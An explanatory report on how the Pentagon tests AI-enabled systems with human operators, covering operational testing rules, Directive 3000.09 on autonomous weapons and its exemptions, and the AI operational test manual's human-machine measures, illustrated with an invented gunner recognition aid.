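# Human-system integration in Pentagon testing of AI-enabled systems

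## Who tests military AI and which rules bind them

Human-system integration is the work of designing, testing and sustaining a system so that people can use it effectively and safely. The Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War alongside Department of Defense, has a dedicated instruction and specialists for this work. Its testing rules address the same concerns and now cover systems that rely on artificial intelligence. Testers of these systems need to know both how well the software performs and how well a soldier performs with it.

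A recognition aid for the gunner of an armored vehicle draws a box around each vehicle in the gunner's sight and adds a label such as "tank" or "truck". The developer can run the software on thousands of stored images and count the correct labels. In an invented example, it gets 95 of every 100 right. A gunner then uses it in a moving vehicle, with a few seconds to decide and the commander talking over the intercom. The gunner misreads ten of the correct labels, perhaps because the word "tank" appears in the red that the crew associates with hostile vehicles, and catches three of the five wrong ones. Together they identify 88 vehicles in 100. With a better display, the pair might well beat the software alone, but a tester cannot predict from the image score whether the gunner will improve or worsen the result.

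The software also has weaknesses. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), gives the example of a model that mislabels an object absent from its training data. The report warns of the consequences when such a label informs a targeting decision.

### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers conduct developmental testing during design to find faults and check that the system meets its technical specifications. The run through stored images is a developmental test. In operational testing, military users operate the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it helps the users accomplish a mission. For the recognition aid, this means having crews use it on a range under time pressure, with dust and decoys present.

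Congress defined operational testing in law as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results (Section 139, in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*). Its purpose is to determine whether weapons or equipment are effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". That phrase describes the people who will eventually fight with the weapon, but it does not quite require such users in the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the current policy on operational testing, does require them, because it defines operational testing as testing "using typical military users". It also bars the contractor's employees from taking part, except in jobs they would do once the system deploys.

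"Effective" and "suitable" have technical meanings. Under Instruction 5000.98, operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions, so testers judge the unit, including its people. If gunners switch off an aid because its boxes clutter their sight, the unit gains nothing, however accurate the labels. Operational suitability is the degree to which the military can field a system and keep it working. It includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, manpower and the "human system interface". An aid could help gunners greatly and still be unsuitable if it needed a specialist to restart it every morning. Testers also evaluate survivability and lethality where they apply.

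The instruction divides operational testing into five kinds of event, and the role of operators differs between them:

- An early operational assessment looks for risks while the technology is still maturing. It may rest on documents, simulations and early test data, so no operator need touch the system.
- An operational assessment can use a version that is not yet ready for production, with trained units "to the maximum extent possible".
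- Initial operational testing supports the decision on full-rate production or full deployment. It must use trained operators in dedicated field tests.
- Follow-on testing checks later changes to the system, its missions or the threats it faces. AI-enabled systems that evolve in service are to have a more dynamic version of it.
- An operational demonstration serves programs on the rapid prototyping and rapid fielding routes.

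The firmest requirement for operators comes late, when changing a display is most expensive. The instruction partly makes up for this by calling for operational realism early in the test program.

Operators can take part in developmental tests too. For defense business systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) calls for developmental testing with "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios", to collect data on the interface before operational testing. The Air Force traditionally treated developmental and operational testing as separate phases, and a system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee concluded that processes built on this clear separation fail for AI, because models need retraining and retesting as conditions change. Under the 2024 instruction, operational testers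 may collect usable data at developmental events, but dedicated operational events are still required.

### What human-systems integration covers

The department's policy on the subject is DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, of April 2022. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page still takes its definition from that instruction: a systems engineering process and a program management effort that analyzes, designs and assesses a system across seven domains. The U.S. Army's *Experiencing HSI* (2023) puts it more simply, as "fitting the system to the Soldier". Applied to the recognition aid, the domains raise questions like these:

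| Domain | A question about the recognition aid |
|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Can the gunner read and interpret a label in the time available? |
| Manpower | Does the aid change how many people the vehicle needs? |
| Personnel | Which aptitudes does the job now demand, and is color vision one of them? |
| Training | How long does a gunner need to learn where the aid goes wrong? |
| Safety and occupational health | Does a lagging display cause nausea or eye strain? |
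| Force protection and survivability | Does the crew spot threats to itself sooner, or stare at the boxes and miss them? |
| Habitability | How much heat and noise does the extra computer add to the crew compartment? |

The domains can conflict. A plainer display may shorten training but hide information that an experienced gunner wants. The Department of War describes the specialists' job as making such trade-offs across domains without replacing the work inside each one. The aim is the best "total system performance", which a presentation hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) defines as what a system achieves when the human is counted along with the hardware and software. Several domains also appear in the definition of suitability, so operational testers have a direct reason to examine them. None of the seven is specific to AI. Whether a gunner believes the labels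 too readily is partly a human factors question and partly a training one, and a program could easily fail to address it under either domain.

Operator-in-the-loop testing is easy to confuse with human-in-the-loop control. In operator-in-the-loop testing, people use the system on realistic tasks and testers measure the joint result. Human-in-the-loop control is a feature of a weapon that requires a person to approve an engagement before it happens. The recognition aid leaves the decision to fire to the gunner, yet its developer could finish it without ever testing it with a gunner. Testers can also involve operators in tests of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Pentagon defines such a weapon by its ability, once activated, to select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Somebody still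 activates the weapon and may need to stop it, and testers can measure how well that person does both. Instruction 5000.98 also lists "human-in-the-loop simulations" among its types of modeling, but there the phrase means only that a real person takes part in a simulation.

### The offices that share the work

Each military department has a test agency that plans and runs operational tests and reports directly to the service chief. According to a National Academies history, this arrangement dates to 1971, when Congress began to require reports of operational test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense then told the services to assign the testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

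Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) in 1983. It oversees realistic testing of major systems and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and Title 10 lets the Director take views to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The same law limits the Director to an advisory role in developmental testing. The most independent office in the testing system can therefore only advise at the stage when problems such as a confusing label on a gunner's display are cheapest to fix.

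The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose staff includes a developmental test office, oversees developmental testing. Under Instruction 5000.98, the Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategies for one category of major programs under oversight. For the other programs under oversight, the Under Secretary independently analyzes the test data and plans and advises the official who decides whether the program proceeds. The two offices share a public Oversight List of the programs they watch.

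The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and coordinates common tools with the other two offices. It does not run a program's operational test.

The program manager is responsible for a system's cost, schedule and performance. The manager also charters the working group that plans the tests, and must confirm that the budget and schedule leave room for testing and for fixing any problems found. A week of range tests with several crews therefore uses time and money from a program whose manager is accountable for delays.

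### Which documents bind

The department's own issuances rank below the statutes. Directives set policy and assign responsibilities, and instructions and manuals add policy and procedures. All three bind the department's components, while guidebooks and frameworks only offer advice. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides by two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), makes the same distinction, with instructions and manuals covering what the department requires and guidebooks covering how practitioners can do it. The Department of War describes its guidebook on autonomous systems as "focused guidance and recommended practices". Ignoring a guidebook may be unwise, but it breaks no rule unless a binding document contains the same requirement.

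Inside a binding document, the force of a sentence depends on its verb. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has the whole range within a few pages:

- "Must" imposes a duty. Testing of the AI model as part of the larger system "must include" its interaction with the human-machine team.
- "May" gives permission. Testing of the model itself "may include" a list of activities, among them trials of the model as a standalone component.
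- "Should" recommends. Datasets "should be operationally representative".
- "Will" usually imposes a duty as well: testers will not share the independent test dataset with the developers. In other places it only predicts, as where the manual notes that testing "will vary" with the role of the AI model.

Testers must evaluate the recognition aid together with its crew but can choose among several options for testing the software alone, which gives priority to the operator. For systems on the Oversight List, the operational test office may approve exceptions even to mandatory requirements.

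Instruction 5000.98 directs the test agencies to test AI-enabled systems under a manual it cites as 5000.97. The department published that manual as 5000.101 on the same day as the instruction.

### From the 2012 directive to December 2026

| Date | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, first version | Binding |
| November 2020 | Instruction 5000.89 on test and evaluation | Binding |
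| April 2022 | Instruction 5000.95 on human-systems integration | Binding |
| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, second version | Binding |
| April 2024 | CDAO framework on testing human-systems integration | Advisory |
| December 2024 | Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 on operational testing | Binding |
| February 2025 | Guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems | Advisory |
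| September 2025 | Guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems | Advisory |

The original 2012 directive listed "human-machine interaction failures" near the top of its possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported within days of its release. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) cancelled and replaced that version.

The 2024 instruction superseded the operational testing provisions of Instruction 5000.89 but left its developmental testing provisions in place. Jordan and Sparrow showed a placeholder for a new developmental issuance, "Future 5000.DT", in June 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) still listed 5000.89 among the governing policies in its September guidebook. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists no replacement for either instruction. This is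 weak evidence that none exists, because the log also omits Instruction 5000.95 and a manual on cyber developmental testing that the department issued early in 2026, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026).

That manual is numbered DOW 5000.103, with the new name in its prefix. Older documents keep their old prefixes. The Department of War's *DTM 26-001* (2026), a June memorandum on public communications about casualties, uses the department's new name but still cites "DoD" directives and instructions.

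Directive 3000.09 is the document most likely to change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that it was last updated in January 2023. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and required a review every year afterwards. CSIS noted that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, another former official, told the outlet that the deadline was tight. The deadline passed in early September. As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version was still the latest known publicly, though the department may have finished a new one without publishing it.

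## What Directive 3000.09 requires of operators and their controls

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that do some of the work of selecting and attacking targets. As Lawfare explained, it determines which weapons need an extra review beyond the ordinary acquisition steps, but it bans no type of weapon. The 2023 revision kept that core. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the revision to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment. People have misread the directive in opposite ways. Michael Horowitz recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots.

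### Which weapons the directive covers

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through to use in combat. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritize targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

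A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called this definition the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023), because the previously undefined phrase had caused considerable confusion about how much a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself.

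The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon system.

### Judgment, controls and training

The directive's central rule requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Scharre, this wording has not changed since 2012, and American diplomats have made it a centerpiece of their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. Because it covers commanders as well as operators, some of the judgment can come hours before an attack, when a commander decides where and when to release a weapon.

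Three further requirements apply to the human-machine interface, meaning the displays and controls through which the operator works. For operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, the interface must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform;
- give transparent feedback on the system's status;
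- provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

On the recognition aid, a gunner should be able to see that the software labels vehicles but leaves the firing to the crew, notice when the camera feed has frozen, and switch off the boxes without searching through a menu. A tester could check all of this with a few crews and a stopwatch, though the directive sets no pass mark. The requirements concern whether operators understand the machine and can work it, and do not directly address whether they make good decisions with it. The display could be legible and correctly report that the software is running normally while the software labels a truck as a tank and the gunner believes it.

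A separate provision, added in 2023, calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". Scharre linked it to deep learning, whose workings are often hard to explain. The relevant personnel need not include the operator, so an engineer who can trace a wrong label a week after the battle might satisfy the provision even if this doesn't help the gunner.

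Each military department, Special Operations Command and any defense agency that develops such weapons must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapon with care, in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. They must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This comes close to a requirement about human performance, but the directive does not require a service to measure, after certifying the training, whether a trained gunner catches more of the aid's mistakes than an untrained one.

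The judgment rule, the interface requirements and the training certification apply to every weapon the directive covers, including the semi-autonomous ones.

### The senior review and the waiver

Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count.

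At the first review, the officials verify that the design includes what commanders and operators will need to exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the program has plans for testing. At the stricter second review, they must verify that the system's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. They must also confirm that the interface meets the three requirements above, and that operators and commanders use the available training and doctrine to understand the weapon's limits.

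This is the only passage where the directive expressly calls for a demonstration that people can exercise judgment with the finished weapon. The text does not define a demonstration, so a program could argue that an afternoon with its most experienced operators qualifies, as two weeks of trials with ordinary crews surely would.

A working group advises the officials. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the General Counsel, the CDAO, the operational test office and the Joint Staff. The membership list does not include the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who sets training policy for these weapons. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. These criteria do not include a redesigned display or a less experienced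 group of operators, although either might call for retesting.

The Department of Defense exempts four classes of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed platforms, against time-critical or saturation attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
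- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

Except for the one covering semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions apply only to weapons that target "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. Programs are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt. Scharre compared this to adding a box to check, so that no weapon is overlooked because nobody asked whether it was exempt.

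Scharre also pointed out that the 2023 text widened the exemptions. The 2012 version exempted a supervised defensive weapon only if people were located with it and could shut it down by hand. The current text also exempts networked defenses that people supervise remotely, and supervised weapons mounted on uncrewed vessels. A remote supervisor may have only the screen and the data link for noticing a malfunction and stopping the weapon. The quality of the interface therefore matters more than it did when supervisors were beside the weapon, yet the exemption removes the express requirement to demonstrate that the interface works.

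The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive a required review "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any one of the under secretaries for policy, acquisition or research, or of the Vice Chairman. The 2012 version listed these officials with "and" and the 2023 version uses "or", so they no longer have to agree. Scharre called the provision in effect an escape clause from the whole approval process. Human Rights Watch, in a February 2023 review, counted it among the policy's significant loopholes.

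The waiver is a real but limited loophole. It exempts a program only from the senior review and the paragraph that mandates it. The judgment rule, interface requirements, training certification and testing requirements still apply, but the program no longer has to satisfy three officials that it has been shown to meet them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it. So when a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, outsiders could not tell whether waivers were part of the reason.

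### Operators in the testing requirements

The testing requirements in Section 3 of the directive apply whichever acquisition route a program takes and whether or not the Secretary's staff oversees its testing. Programs must verify and validate hardware and software, and carry out realistic developmental and operational testing. They must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", test against cyberattack, and check that any AI is robust. They must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data. After initial operational testing, they must check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features.

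Section 3 does not contain the words "operator", "human" or "interface". It does not require a trial with operators or set any measure of human performance, such as how quickly a supervisor can halt an engagement or how often a gunner rejects a false label. A program manager under pressure to cut a test could find that the section expressly requires the reprogramming check but not a week of range testing with crews.

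Defenders of the text can reasonably point out that Instruction 5000.98 already requires typical military users in operational testing and counts the interface toward suitability, so Section 3 brings in both requirements when it calls for such testing. That means operators must take part, but it doesn't specify exactly what testers must record. Testers could have an ordinary gunner operate the system and log every hit and software fault without checking whether the gunner noticed a wrong label. The argument also has little bearing on developmental testing.

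The glossary supports a second reply. As in 2012, it lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, and Section 3 is meant to show that weapons are robust enough to minimize failures. A test program that ignored operators' mistakes would leave out part of what the department counts as failure. This reading seems right, but it does not provide a threshold. Under the same definition, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives. The policy section now requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons are robust, whereas the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure".

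To count unintended engagements, testers also need to know what commanders and operators intended, because the directive defines such engagements by that intent. Suppose a gunner destroys a truck that the aid labeled as a tank. The gunner meant to fire at the object in the sight, but did not mean to destroy a truck. To classify the event, a tester needs to know what the gunner believed at the time as well as where the round landed.

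The omission may also reflect a division of labor. Under the directive, the operational test office oversees standards for realistic operational testing, including data collection. The research under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI elements of these weapons, which would presumably include an ordinary display. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted in June 2026 that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is normal for a high-level policy that leaves such guidance to the CDAO. Protection for operators therefore depends heavily on what those other offices write.

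### Four cases

The definitions and exemptions place four systems as follows:

| System | Class | Senior review | Interface, training and testing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks its own targets in an area | Autonomous | Required twice, unless waived | Apply |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt in its defensive role | Apply |
| Gunner's recognition aid | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt | Apply |
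| Headquarters software that nominates targets | Outside the directive, if it is not a weapon system | None | Do not apply |

A munition that an operator sends to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a tank model is not a specific target group and the munition therefore selects its own targets. The directive requires it to finish its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Scharre read this as ruling out autonomous weapons with no limits of time or geography. Nobody looks through a sight at the moment of attack, so the operator exercises judgment almost entirely in deciding to launch. A useful demonstration would have operators predict which vehicles in a mixed area the munition will strike, then compare their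 predictions with what it does.

Small changes in how such a weapon is used can determine whether it requires review. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the 2023 revision, noted that a munition which circles and waits for the right moment to strike a target already chosen by a person does not trigger review. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), described a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may seek out and attack the tanks one by one as members of the group the operator selected.

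Tan's other example is the Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive has said that an operator makes the final decision. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function, so an operating procedure can keep a drone like this out of senior review. Safety then depends partly on whether tired operators follow the procedure, but an exempt drone skips the review in which officials would have checked this.

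The Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship-defense gun, has been in service since the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026). The directive exempts such a gun from senior review when it is used under supervision against missiles heading for a crewed ship. The case for the exemption is that a crew that had to approve each shot might lose the ship.

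The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the Pentagon's categories are imprecise. Its example is a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Depending on its mode, the gun could count as semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous. The 2023 text partly addresses this problem by denying the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with a mode intended to be autonomous. Such a weapon must qualify for another exemption or go through review.

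The word "supervised" poses a harder problem. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If a gun acts faster than people can react, a crew could test whether its operator can stop it in time by running drills in which the gun wrongly tracks a friendly aircraft. Section 3 calls for realistic testing, which could include such a drill. The exemption depends on the operator's ability to intervene in time, but no provision expressly requires anyone to run the drill before relying on the exemption.

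**The recognition aid.** The directive is best read as treating a vehicle with a recognition aid built into its gunner's sight as a semi-autonomous weapon system, even though the aid never fires anything. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes weapon systems whose software identifies potential targets or cues them to operators, and its purpose statement mentions armed platforms "operated by onboard personnel". The directive excludes unguided munitions, which may include the gun's shells, but that exclusion does not extend to the armed vehicle. The same software on a tablet with no connection to the gun would have a stronger case for falling outside the directive.

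The aid in the sight therefore has to meet the interface requirements, its gunners need certified training, and Section 3 applies. The aid is exempt from senior review because the gunner still selects the target. But if crews under fire accept nearly every label, the software effectively picks the targets, and the vehicle is still classified as semi-autonomous. The directive does not require a program to find out how often this happens.

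A program at a headquarters sifts sensor data and proposes a list of targets. An officer approves some of them and passes them to a unit that will strike. Horowitz and Kahn, who is a former Pentagon adviser, wrote that such decision-support systems "are not weapon systems". They divided military operations into a decision to begin, a targeting process and the use of particular weapons, and placed this software in the targeting process. On that view, the directive does not cover the software and so does not guarantee the officer an interface standard or certified training, even though a wrong entry on the list could do far more harm than a target wrongly boxed in one gunner's sight. Other rules, including the manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, may still apply.

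CSIS argued the opposite, that the software chain from sensor to strike should be treated as a weapon system itself. The directive's text gives this view some support, because it defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which is close to what the software does. But the directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's dictionary of military terms and excludes everything else. Horowitz and Kahn describe the current wording more accurately, but CSIS has the better argument about where the human decision now takes place, since the crew at the end of the chain may know little about the target beyond what the headquarters sent.

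### The dispute over "appropriate"

The directive deliberately leaves the "appropriate" level of human judgment undefined. Just Security cited a 2016 statement by the U.S. Mission to the United Nations that the right level varies with the circumstances in which a weapon operates. The four cases illustrate this. The ship's crew has seconds to respond to missiles over open water, while the operator of the munition may have hours but will not see the target before impact. Requiring approval of every shot would cripple the gun's defense of the ship, but a rule loose enough for the gun would be reckless for a munition searching a valley with villages in it.

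Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. The group also criticized the deletion of several references to "control", which it considers broader than judgment because it includes the physical act needed to prevent harm as well as the mental judgment. A Pentagon official told a civil society briefing that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The official also said that the change from "shall" to "will" throughout the text merely followed the department's style guide.

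For a weapon under senior review, the three officials must verify that its users can exercise appropriate judgment, so in practice they decide. For an exempt weapon, the duty falls on the service that designs it and certifies its operators, which has an interest in finding its own weapon acceptable. The complaint that nobody is responsible for deciding is therefore only partly right. Human Rights Watch prefers the standard "meaningful human control", but Just Security found it as ambiguous as "appropriate judgment".

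The critics have a stronger case about the lack of any standard for an individual weapon. Weapons vary enough to justify leaving a single number out of the directive, but that doesn't justify a program leaving the word undefined for its own weapon. The makers of the recognition aid could specify that, after a set amount of training, gunners must reject a stated share of false labels within the time a real engagement allows. The ship's gun could have a limit on how long a crew takes to stop it. Testers could then pass or fail a system on human judgment, which they cannot do with the present wording alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would spell out the principle in law.

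The directive already provides a route to such standards. It instructs the research under secretary and the CDAO to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles on AI, the first of which requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The two officials must therefore make the same undefined phrase testable, at least where a weapon uses AI.

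The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could also bring back the language of control. Its memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Testers could measure that by timing how long it takes to notice and correct a fault. The definition does not require a person to take the corrective action, so a second program that monitors and corrects the first might satisfy it.

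## What the operational test manual tells testers to measure

Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic operational testing but does not specify what testers must record about a system's operators. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (the AI manual) supplies much of that detail. The operational test office issued the manual partly under the directive's authority, but it also covers AI-enabled systems that are not weapons. It therefore applies to the headquarters software that nominates targets, unless that software uses generative AI or another technique the manual excludes. The recognition aid is a more typical case because the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as thousands of pictures marked "tank" or "truck".

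Test agencies must collect the data they need to judge a system's effectiveness and suitability, and the manual lists what those judgments must take into account. The list includes a heading for "human-machine integration" with eight items under it. Testers may add items but have no general permission to drop any. The manual describes each item in a sentence or less and gives no method for measuring it, so testers have to work out what each one means for the system they are testing.

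### The eight matters, applied to the recognition aid

Testers need to understand in detail what the system "(including the human)" should do, how it should do it, and what might stop it. For the recognition aid, the words in parentheses make the gunner part of the system under test. Testers need to watch crews and write down an engagement step by step. The gunner scans, the aid draws a box, the gunner reads the label and checks it against the vehicle's shape, the commander decides, and the gunner fires. The tester notes the time available for each step and the likely failures, such as dust on the lens or a box that lags behind a moving vehicle.

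Usability covers the interface, the user's experience and "user-friendliness". A tester would time how long gunners take to find and read a label, count the labels they misread, and have them rate the display after each run. In the invented example, the software labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, and the gunner misreads ten of those 95 labels. Ratings alone probably wouldn't reveal these errors, since gunners usually don't know when they have misread a label.

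The provision on accuracy covers how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and how much work it can handle. Testers could measure all of this for the aid without anyone in the gunner's seat, by logging correct labels on the range, boxes drawn around haystacks, the delay between a vehicle's appearance and its label, and how many vehicles the software can label at once before it slows down.

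The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous. The manual's glossary defines it, for AI, as the percentage of correct predictions a model makes on a dataset, which gives the aid 95 percent. But the provision refers to the system's assigned tasks, and if the system includes the human, the relevant figure is the 88 vehicles in 100 that the gunner and the software identify together. A program that reports only the 95 percent can cite the glossary's definition. A tester needs both figures, because the difference between them shows how much performance is lost between what the screen shows and what the gunner decides.

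Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both within its expected range of conditions and outside it. They could stop a trial just before a label appears and ask the gunner what the aid will display and whether it will be right. Some vehicles should be easy to identify, while others should be under camouflage netting, behind smoke, or of types missing from the training data. A gunner who expects trouble with the netted vehicle understands the aid better than one who expects a correct label every time. To design such a trial, testers need to know roughly the conditions in which the aid begins to fail. A separate provision helps by requiring test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits.

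The vaguest of the eight items is the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which includes the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions. On a literal reading, a questionnaire about whether gunners trust the aid would be enough, and a gunner who believed every label would count as a success. The manual does not mention that confidence can be too high. Testers would learn more by recording the gunner's confidence in each label and comparing it with whether the label was right.

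The requirement that comes closest to filling the gap in Directive 3000.09 concerns the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" in time to prevent unintended results. A tester would feed the aid's display some false labels, a frozen picture and a few boxes that drift off their vehicles, then record whether and how quickly the gunner notices, what the gunner does next, and whether that prevents a wrong shot. The tester should also count the correct labels the gunner rejects, because otherwise a gunner who ignores the aid altogether would get a perfect score for catching its mistakes.

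Natural errors may be too rare to give a useful measurement. In the invented example, the gunner catches three of five wrong labels. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 70 percent, but an aid that errs five times in 100 would have to label about 2,000 vehicles to produce 100 errors. Testers can save time by planting false labels, but gunners who see many of them will become more suspicious than they would be in battle. The manual also requires testers to combine live equipment with simulation so that they can safely explore failures, such as a crew firing on a mislabeled friendly vehicle.

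The instructions and resources that users receive are easier to evaluate. Testers can give crews only the handbook and training that the Army plans to issue, then watch them restart the aid, clean its sensor and explain when to trust its labels less. Each call to the contractor's engineer is evidence of a gap in the handbook. The manual includes maintenance and support in this evaluation, so mechanics should take part as well as gunners.

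Finally, testers must evaluate the operational effectiveness and suitability of "human-machine teaming", a term that the manual's glossary does not define. For the aid, this means measuring over whole missions how many vehicles the crew identifies correctly, how soon it fires at the right one, and how often it engages a civilian or friendly vehicle. If a crew does badly, the other seven measures, which include reading errors, predictions and reaction times, should help explain why and help the program decide whether to change the display, the training or the software.

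### Where else operators appear in the manual

Provisions outside the list of eight also cover operators. The manual requires testers to test the AI model's interaction with the human-machine team and to evaluate the consequences of potential errors. With the recognition aid, those consequences depend on how people respond. If the aid labels a truck as a "tank", the crew may destroy it, or the commander may spot the mistake and call off the shot. Testers can find out which is more likely only by observing how the crew responds to the error.

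The manual also requires every test strategy, the document that commits a program to test events and resources before testing starts, to "include the human-machine teaming evaluation strategy". This could matter a great deal, because crews and range time that are missing from the strategy may also be missing from the budget. But the manual does not specify what the evaluation strategy should contain. The list that contains this requirement names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for the model. For the label "tank", precision is the share of vehicles given that label that are tanks, and recall is the share of real tanks that get the label. The list names no metric for the human-machine team, so a program could comply by writing a paragraph that promises to observe crews and collect their comments.

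The manual is more specific about method in one general statement, which says testing "will involve" approaches from the science of human-machine teaming, including "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". For the aid, testers could use an eye tracker to measure how long gunners stare at the boxes instead of scanning for threats. They could also measure heart rate under time pressure, or black out the sight without warning and ask the gunner where the vehicles were. The stated purpose is "to inform system development", so this work belongs early in the program. Taken literally, the statement applies to every system the manual covers, but it probably isn't meant to, since monitoring clerks' heart rates would be hard to justify when testing software that predicts demand for spare parts.

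Testers must also take into account the department's five ethical principles for AI. The first principle requires "appropriate" judgment, so operational testers must evaluate it, but the manual again gives no measure. The manual refers testers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics.

### Two meanings of workload

The manual's provision on accuracy uses workload "to measure how much work the system can handle", meaning the system's capacity. Human-factors specialists use the word for the demands that a task places on a person. A system with high capacity can still overload its user. For example, an aid might label 12 vehicles at once without slowing, but 12 labeled boxes in a narrow sight may be more than a gunner can deal with.

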